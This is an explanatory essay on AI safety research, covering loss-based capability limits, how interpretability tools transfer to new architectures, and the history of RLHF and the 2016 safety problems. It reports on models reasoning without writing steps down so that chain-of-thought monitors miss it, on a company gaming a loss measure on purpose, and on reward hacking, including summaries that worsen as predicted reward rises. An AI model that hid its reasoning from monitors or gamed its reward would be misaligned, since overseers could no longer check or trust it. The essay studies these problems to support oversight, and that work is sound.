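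METR now puts the ratio at four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

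The acceleration, if it is real, may have a more ordinary explanation than a better scaling law. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests one in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and used compute that had been available for some time. The slow decline before 2026 would then be as unusual as the fast one after it. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

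A plot of loss against time can't show which of these accounts is right, because it combines the growth of $C$ with changes in $A$ and $\gamma$. Plotting loss against training compute would help, but OpenAI's figures are arranged by date. Anthropic has since released its own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measured loss on different data, so the two curves aren't directly comparable.

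### What a loss limit would miss

The first difficulty with a shared limit is that loss per token depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss on each one. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. The one that splits the passage into 130 tokens has a loss per token of 0.92, about the same as GPT-4's in the table, while the one that splits it into 175 has a loss per token of 0.69, within the range that worries Pachocki. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

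Researchers can mostly solve this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also have to agree on a text that no company had trained on. A well-designed measurement standard could deal with both issues.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for using pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Techkoll reports Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities while hardly changing the loss, but quotes no figures from either company on this point.

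OpenAI's record fits that description. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training stages and the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster on three of its four measures around the time those models appeared. A limit set in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released up to the end of 2025.

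In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no corresponding change in two broad indices of capability. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model can improve at that without any change in its loss, and the balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted over time. Loss and capability are clearly related, but at OpenAI progress on each has sped up at different times.

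Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a loss limit would not prevent. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with parameters anyone can download. He then used that loss and the release date to predict each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

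Among models with equal loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points with each later year of release. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the strongest closed models, capping loss would slow progress by about half at most.

Ivanov thinks it far from certain that it holds for them. The open models improved this way while their developers were also free to lower the loss. Under a limit, developers would have a strong reason to move money and researchers into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so progress at a fixed loss might speed up, or it might slow down if those methods need ever better pretrained models. Ivanov also notes that halving the rate might be worth doing, and could even be about the right amount. His results were similar whether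 he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This weakens another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's choice of code makes recent models look better because developers now train them more heavily on it.

A company could also raise its measured loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, even though it could be arbitrarily capable. An inspector would notice that trick, but there may be less obvious ones.

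### A rule that is general about architecture and specific about training

A loss limit is very general in the sense that it would have remained applicable through every change of architecture described so far. It applies to convolutional, recurrent and attention-based language models, with or without experts, and to models trained by any optimiser. Nobody would have to decide whether Kimi K3 is still a transformer in order to apply it.

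But the rule also contains a design assumption that most of a system's ability comes from pretraining on text. For the largest K2-Horizon model, for example, the pretraining loss measures the network before any reinforcement learning. As later training stages contribute more, the same limit permits more capable systems. Byrnes's brain-like AGI is the extreme case, since it could become dangerous without ever having a pretraining loss.

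It therefore makes sense to combine a loss limit with tests of the finished system, which Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for. These tests would register the effects of reinforcement learning, and loss might warn of abilities that no one had thought to test, but neither would show what a system is trying to do.

Some details of the architecture still matter even for a rule based on loss. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning. That supports Pachocki's choice of measure, because a monitor cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down. But draganover adds that changes in architecture can increase this ability further, and cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes tokens through the same layers more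 than once, as GLM-5.4 does. Two models with equal loss could then differ in how much reasoning they can do without writing it down, so a regulator would need to know how many times each one repeats its layers.

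## Interpretability tools when the architecture changes

Unlike a limit on pretraining loss, which can be applied without looking inside a network, interpretability research tries to work out what the layers are computing. Its tools read activations, the numbers each layer produces while the network processes an input. One would therefore expect a change of architecture to damage this work more than most safety research.

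People hope that interpretability tools will catch problems that tests of behaviour miss, such as a model that gives false answers only in situations nobody thought to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the idea that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". Researchers have directly tested the narrower question of whether the tools still work on a new architecture.

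### Circuits in an image network

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network also called GoogLeNet, and made three claims that it called speculative. The first is that a network's basic units are features, each corresponding to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can read as small algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

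Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture that activated one of these neurons, it gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family began to respond. The weights showed that each neuron added up the outputs of simpler curve detectors at points along its own curve and subtracted the outputs of detectors for the opposite orientation. The researchers then set the weights of a replacement by hand, using only this explanation, and it behaved much like the original.

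Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons have five unrelated meanings each, a single weight between them mixes 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks give neurons several meanings to store more features than they have neurons, and they called this superposition. In one layer they found a neuron that detected only cars, but the next layer spread the car feature across neurons that mostly detected dogs.

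Two neurons can hold three features in this way. Suppose the direction for "car" is (1, 0), for "dog" (−0.5, 0.87) and for "flower" (−0.5, −0.87). A picture with only a car, at strength 2, gives the activations (2, 0). To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. The result is 2 for the car and −1 for each of the others, and the layer can turn the negative values into zero. With a car and a dog, both at strength 2, the activations are about (1, 1.73), and both features read as 1, half their true strength. So superposition works best for features that rarely appear together.

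Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for the third claim was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in several networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and a residual network, but all were convolutional image classifiers. If the claim turned out to be mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

### What transformers required

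The next major change was from convolutional image networks to transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models.

InceptionV1 sets each neuron's negative values to zero, which makes individual neurons a natural place to start looking for features. A transformer's residual stream has no such step. Rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by 90 degrees could change a token's vector from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) without changing the model's behavior, so a single entry has no meaning of its own. Researchers could still treat features as directions, but they could no longer expect to learn much from inspecting the stream one number at a time.

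Attention was the other problem, since nothing in InceptionV1 resembles it. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information between tokens. Elhage and colleagues analysed each head as two separate parts. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies.

They applied this to tiny transformers with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward parts. The two-layer models contained a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears early in a passage and then "Harry" appears again. A head in the first layer has already marked "Potter" with the information that "Harry" came before it. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, finds the token with that mark and raises the probability of "Potter" as the next word. The circuit also works on repeated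 sequences of random tokens, which suggests that it implements a general rule rather than a list of memorised phrases.

The researchers reported that large models also contain many induction heads. But feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the clearest way to understand those layers was to find neurons with a single meaning, which superposition again made difficult.

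### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers record a layer's activations $h$ on many inputs and train the autoencoder to rebuild each one from a few entries in a long list of directions. Its loss is

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ gives the strength of each one, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the training penalises using many of them. In the example with two neurons, the activations (2, 0) could mean a car at strength 2, or a car at 3 with a dog and a flower at 1 each, because the dog and flower partly cancel the car. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but their strengths add up to 2 and 5, so the penalty is lower for the car alone. In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand, so the autoencoder has to learn them as well.

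Researchers developed sparse autoencoders mainly on language models, but the method assumes little about the architecture, only that a few directions at a time can approximate the activations well. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied it to the image network where the circuits work began. Earlier researchers had found no neurons for curves at some orientations, and the autoencoder found features for several of these. It also split up the activity of a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. Most of that activity came from two single-curve features and one double-curve feature, and the double-curve feature shrank as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty.

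The architecture still caused one difficulty. Some InceptionV1 layers have separate branches with filters of different sizes. To save computation, Gorton trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within the branch that suited it best. Later experiments on whole layers showed that many features are spread across branches. The features Gorton had found were valid, but single-branch autoencoders would miss others. Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey of the network.

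Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can have several meanings even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined features of this kind with the earlier analysis of attention. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of a transformer's feed-forward parts using features that are easier to interpret. Substituting the transcoder for those parts gives a replacement model that people can study instead of the original.

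In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. These were fairly hard cases, because the researchers used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they correct for the remaining errors and hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, which they can draw as a graph.

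For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters. "National" seemed to have little influence. The researchers think it mainly affected where the attention heads attended, which the method cannot explain because it holds the attention patterns fixed.

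They also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released to the public. Changing a feature's strength usually had the effects that the graph predicted, with some exceptions. This check matters because two networks can produce the same output in different ways. Barez and colleagues point out that the original model may still contain a circuit for deception even if a search of the replacement model finds none.

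The ideas of features, circuits and superposition all came from the work on InceptionV1, but the procedure for tracing circuits is now closely tied to the transformer. It replaces the model's feed-forward parts and holds its attention patterns fixed. Most layers of Kimi K3 update a memory and have no ordinary attention patterns, so anyone tracing circuits there would first have to decide what to hold fixed instead.

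### Three transformer tools on recurrent networks

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three interpretability methods designed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent designs with fixed-size memory.

The first method changes a model's behaviour with a steering vector. The researchers used pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending in the answer that shows a certain behaviour and the other in the opposite answer. They averaged the residual stream for each group and subtracted:

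$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behaviour}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{opposite})$$

Adding $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely. The tests covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct.

For a fair comparison, a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters was paired with BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same dataset. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and for several behaviours it did almost nothing in either model. In a larger pair, RWKV responded less than the transformer Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently. Steering therefore transferred to the new architectures, though its effect was modest even in transformers.

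Recurrent networks also have a memory, which gave the researchers a new place to add a steering vector. They made one from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", and RWKV then wrote a story in French about a dog. Steering the memory and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects.

The second method, the tuned lens, shows how a model's prediction develops as successive layers add to the residual stream. An older method, the logit lens, produces a provisional prediction of the next token by applying the network's final step to a token's vector partway through, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens first applies a small correction, learned separately for each layer, to bring the provisional prediction as close as possible to the final one. On Mamba and RWKV, as on transformers, the tuned lens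 beat the logit lens at every layer and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers it tended to predict the input token, because these models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

Paulo and colleagues explain that the tuned lens transferred so easily because, in principle, it depends on only one feature of the transformer, the pre-norm residual block, which Mamba and RWKV also have. In such a block, a layer rescales its input before computing what to add to the residual stream. The original 2017 transformer instead rescaled the vector after each addition, and the researchers were unsure whether the lens would work on that design. Replacing attention with recurrence does not violate the tuned lens's assumption about residual blocks, but a new kind of residual connection, like those in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, might.

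The third method is meant to recover knowledge that a model doesn't express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on 11 sets of questions, so that each model answered correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and made systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the residual stream, to identify correct answers on easy questions with Alice. They then tested whether the probes could still do this on hard questions with Bob, which the model had learned to answer wrongly.

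The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best simple probe, which uses the difference between two averages, scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Every type of probe trained this way averaged above 0.7 on Mamba.

Scores on individual tasks ranged from about 0.98 on judging the sentiment of a text to chance on two of the arithmetic tasks, where the probes on BTLM also failed. On one of the two, modular addition, Mamba's own answers with Alice were barely better than guessing, so there was little knowledge for the probes to find. A related test, which uses unusual patterns in the probes' outputs to tell Bob's questions from Alice's, worked slightly less well on Mamba than on the transformer.

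### Circuits in Mamba

Steering vectors, lenses and probes treat a layer's activations as a whole and don't explain how the network computes them. Circuits depend more on the network's layout. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences like "Then Ann, Ben and Carl went to the shop. Carl and Ann gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ben".

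The researchers relied mainly on patching, in which they ran the model on a sentence with one name changed, saved a layer's activations, and inserted them into a run on the original sentence. If the answer changes, the layer carries information that affects it. Several tests of this kind pointed to layer 39 as a bottleneck. The researchers then averaged that layer's activations for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model favour the new name more than 95% of the time, so the layer evidently represents names as directions in its activation space.

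Patching and two automatic tools for finding circuits carried over from transformers to Mamba, but researchers had to adapt them. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, but in Mamba it can move through a short convolution or the memory, so an experiment designed to block it has to block both routes.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also found that the convolution in layer 39 of Mamba shifts each name forward by one token before it enters the memory, though they do not know why. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found the same shift in Mamba's circuits, which they called the "Off-by-One motif", but saw no such tendency in transformers. A researcher who looked for a name's contribution to Mamba's memory at the position of the name itself would therefore miss it.

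### A tool that needed repairs

Some tools still run on a new architecture but give wrong results. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, divides a model's output score among the words of the input to show which of them mattered. The shares should add up to the score. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) found that applying the method directly to Mamba broke this rule in three kinds of component.

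The simplest is a gate, which multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the output is 6. A basic version of the method multiplies each number by the slope of the output with respect to it. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second. The total is 12, double the amount to be shared out. The researchers corrected this by treating half of the output as a constant, which reduces each share to 3.

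The repaired method treats the numbers that control what Mamba's memory keeps and adds as constants for the given input. Ameisen and colleagues later did much the same when they held attention patterns fixed. As in their work, the explanation presumably leaves out why the network kept what it kept. The repaired method identified which inputs mattered far better than the original method applied to Mamba unchanged. It also beat methods that first rewrite Mamba's recurrence as a form of attention.

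The doubled total was at least easy to check, because the method has a rule for what the total should be. A method without such a rule could fail on a new architecture without anyone noticing, because it would still produce plausible numbers.

The tests on recurrent networks make it possible to state what each tool assumes about a design:

| Tool | What the network must have | Result on recurrent networks |
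|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | A vector for each token that researchers can add to | Work, with somewhat smaller effects |
| Tuned lens | Pre-norm residual blocks | Works |
| Probes | Readable activations, and some questions with known answers | Work about as well |
| Patching and circuit search | Known routes by which information moves between tokens | Work after adaptation |
| Relevance propagation | A valid rule for every kind of component | Needed three new rules for Mamba |
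| Analysis of attention heads | Attention | Possible only after rewriting the recurrence as attention |

None of these assumptions requires the network to be a transformer, although the last nearly does. The tests all used small models, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

### Experts, hybrids and diffusion

Mixture-of-experts layers are a more pressing problem than Mamba, because most large open models now use them. Barez and colleagues explain that patching one layer can change which experts the routers in later layers pick. If the model's answer then changes, the cause could be the information the researcher inserted or the switch of experts.

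The number of possible routes also makes it harder to search for circuits. The largest K2-Horizon model routes each token to 8 of 192 experts in most of its layers, which allows about 40 trillion combinations in a single layer.

Changes within the attention layer can help interpretability. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. Developers adopted this design because it makes models cheaper to run, but *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that it also makes circuits in larger models easier to analyse. Research on models that mix attention with recurrent layers is at an earlier stage, though *The Key Handoff* (2026) examines how they retrieve information from earlier in a text.

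Barez and colleagues are most doubtful about diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over several rounds. Many interpretability methods measure behaviour using the next token, for example by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a harmful request. A diffusion model has no single next token, and they write that many techniques and findings "do not directly apply" to it. The tuned lens, which takes the next token as its target, works on Mamba, which is not a transformer. It would need a new target for diffusion models, even though many of them are built from transformer layers.

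### Whether different networks learn the same things

If different networks learn much the same things, researchers could expect findings as well as tools to transfer between them. Olah and colleagues' third claim was an early version of this idea. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which networks trained separately on similar tasks move towards a shared way of representing the world.

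Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality claim. In the weak version, networks learn similar algorithms but may represent the information differently, while in the strong version their representations also converge. They find the weak version better supported, since the same kinds of features, attention patterns and circuits appear in different models. Most of the evidence for the strong version comes from numerical measures of similarity, and in 2026 Gröger, Koepke and their colleagues found those results fragile.

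The comparison of Mamba with transformers fits this assessment. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both and found that most of the features were similar. That alone would leave room for doubt, because different features can respond to nearly the same inputs, as a fur detector and a dog detector often would. Olah and colleagues had warned of this problem. But Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba's circuits for continuing repeated text have a structure analogous to the transformer's, which is harder to explain as a coincidence. The off-by-one shift shows that the details can differ.

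Most of the successful transfers needed weak universality at most. Paulo and colleagues repeated the steering procedure on Mamba to get a new vector, rather than adding one taken from a transformer, and they also retrained the probes on the new model. Even if strong universality holds, this step might still be necessary, because two networks can arrange their features in the same pattern but along different axes, like two copies of a map turned in different directions.

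A trained probe or steering vector can also fail on the model it was made for. Barez and colleagues note that both can become much less reliable on inputs that differ from those used to build them. These finished tools are therefore the least durable product of this work, and users would have to keep checking them even if the architecture never changed.

Adapting the tools still takes time. Mamba appeared in 2023, and by the end of 2024 researchers had tested or adapted steering vectors, lenses, probes, relevance propagation, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis for it. That is quick for academic research, and much of the earlier work remained useful. But Moonshot needed only about three months to change the attention in Kimi K3. If developers put a new design into use that quickly, they may rely on it before anyone has adapted the tools for inspecting it.

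## Pretraining, human feedback and the safety problems named in 2016

Training has changed as much as architecture. In the early 2010s, developers mostly trained a network either by showing it labelled examples, as Krizhevsky and colleagues did with AlexNet, or by starting it from random behaviour and rewarding whatever scored well, as DeepMind did with programs that played Atari games. Today's language models go through several stages of training, and one of them, learning from human preferences, began as safety research.

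### Pretraining and instruction tuning

In pretraining, a network predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a short text, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average is 0.77. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on tens of trillions of tokens.

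After pretraining, a model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Given an exam question, it may write another exam question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting web pages is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, reduces this mismatch. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the model trains on those answers with the same loss as in pretraining.

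That loss does not reflect how much an error matters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) notes that the loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a slightly different synonym. The loss also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses both problems by using people's preferences between outputs.

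### A reward learned from comparisons

RLHF first trains a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, $r$. When a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, the reward model's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that a person would prefer $a$. If the reward is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, that probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 when the person prefers $a$. If the person had preferred $b$, the loss would have been 1.31, and gradient descent would have made a larger update, moving the two rewards towards each other. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes neither the probability nor the loss.

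The language model then trains to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made one answer 100 times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or 0.46. If that answer has a reward of 2, its score after the penalty is 1.54, lower than that of an answer with a reward of 1.8 whose probability has not changed. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the model's answers varied and similar to the ones the reward model has learned to judge.

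The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a worse one 90% of the time, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the good answer's share rises to 45%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 99.96%. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero probability, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

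This is why the order of the stages matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of this kind of training, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed. Every attempt failed and earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing. After a short round of supervised training on a few hundred good examples, some attempts passed, and the model could learn from the difference in reward.

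### Robots and Atari games in 2017

The frontier version of this method was first developed for tasks that didn't involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems for goals that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. They linked this to concerns that the objectives of AI systems might not match human values.

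A contractor watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, using the loss above with predicted rewards summed over each clip. Meanwhile, a second network learned to earn that reward, producing new clips for people to compare. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless choice would not distort the reward too much.

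On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback beat training the same algorithm on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q\*bert, the system never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

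In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, although nobody had a formula for one. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, so the result is little evidence of how well contractors would have done.

The method was cheap. People judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

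In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning. A system trained this way to play Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it sometimes kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback as the system learns.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

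Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to transformers that summarised Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries from the group's 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time.

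They also trained against an earlier reward model for longer than was useful. At first the summaries improved. Then people began to like them less while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually a higher reward meant a worse summary.

InstructGPT, from 2022, extended RLHF to almost any request a user might type. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, four to nine per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, 21% of its answers included made-up information, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it did no better on tests for bias.

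| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Clips of 1–2 seconds | Short summaries | Answers to all kinds of request |
| Human preference data | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| Starting point | Untrained network | Pretrained transformer, tuned on summaries | GPT-3, tuned on demonstrations |
| Penalty for drift from the starting model | No | Yes | Yes |
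| When people gave feedback | Throughout training | In large batches | Mostly before reinforcement learning |

### What the 2017 method assumed

Christiano and colleagues did not assume a transformer, pretraining or even language. They wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the task would do. Their design assumptions concerned the relation between the system and the people judging it:

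| Design assumption | InstructGPT, 2022 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can change behaviour through a reward | Holds | Holds |
| The system can make many attempts for people to compare | Holds | Holds, but each attempt is long |
| A non-expert can tell which attempt is better | Mostly holds | Often fails |
| One number can represent what people want | Holds roughly, since labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time | Holds only as far as tests or rubrics capture the task |

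The first two assumptions are general enough that they have held through every change of design since. The third depends on how capable the system is, so it can fail even if the architecture and training recipe stay the same. A person can judge a backflip in a second or two, but an expert may need most of a day to judge a large change to an operating system.

### Human feedback in the recipes of 2026

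Open recipes from 2026 still use RLHF, though often in a changed form. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes training first on tasks that a program can check, then adding a separate RLHF stage to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an RLHF stage that uses no new human labels because an existing open reward model provides the reward.

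Some developers have replaced the reward model's single number with a written judgement. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a language model reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar judge, trained on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. DeepSeek went further with V4, where the model being trained also grades answers against written rubrics. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations.

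Others leave out human preferences. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says a program can check the answer to every task in its reinforcement learning data, so the developers avoided using a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the training. According to *What Broke &amp; Why*, developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. The drift penalty is also optional. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports good results without one.

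RLHF has transferred as a method. People could repeat the 2017 procedure for chatbots with new data and almost the same formula for learning from comparisons, though they could not have reused the 2017 reward models. It is unknown how large a part human preferences play in the strongest closed models.

### Five problems from 2016

RLHF is the best result of early safety research, so judging the whole field by it would be misleading. A fairer sample is the list of five problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote down in advance in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

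| Problem | What the robot might do | A remedy proposed by 2020 | Use on current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | A penalty for changing the world | Problem remains, remedy unused |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees it | An opponent that looks for flaws in the reward | Problem, concept and remedy all current |
| Scalable supervision | Throw away a phone because it can't keep asking whose it is | A reward model trained on a few human judgements | Remedy widely used, but no longer enough |
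| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Starting from demonstrations instead of random actions | Remedy standard, alongside isolation |
| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | Fresh feedback as behaviour changes | Remedy in use, problem only reduced |

### Side effects, impact measures and gridworlds

A robot rewarded for moving a box has no reason to avoid the vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else it might break. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment.

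The obvious way to penalize side effects is to compare the room with how it looked at the start, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A better way is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This also has difficulties, since doing nothing is not safe when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy.

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising the robot for making situations unreachable. Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements and the vase is intact in five of them. Breaking the vase makes those five permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 5/10. Moving a chair incurs almost no penalty, because the robot can move it back.

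No developer is known to have trained a frontier model with an impact measure of this kind. One likely reason is that an agent with access to a computer and the internet faces too many situations for anyone to list or compare. Another is that pretraining makes the penalty less necessary, because a language model learns from it a lot about what people don't want broken, and a user can tell the model to leave other files alone. Developers also rely on permissions, and many coding tools ask the user before the model acts outside a set area. This works whether or not the model tries to avoid side effects.

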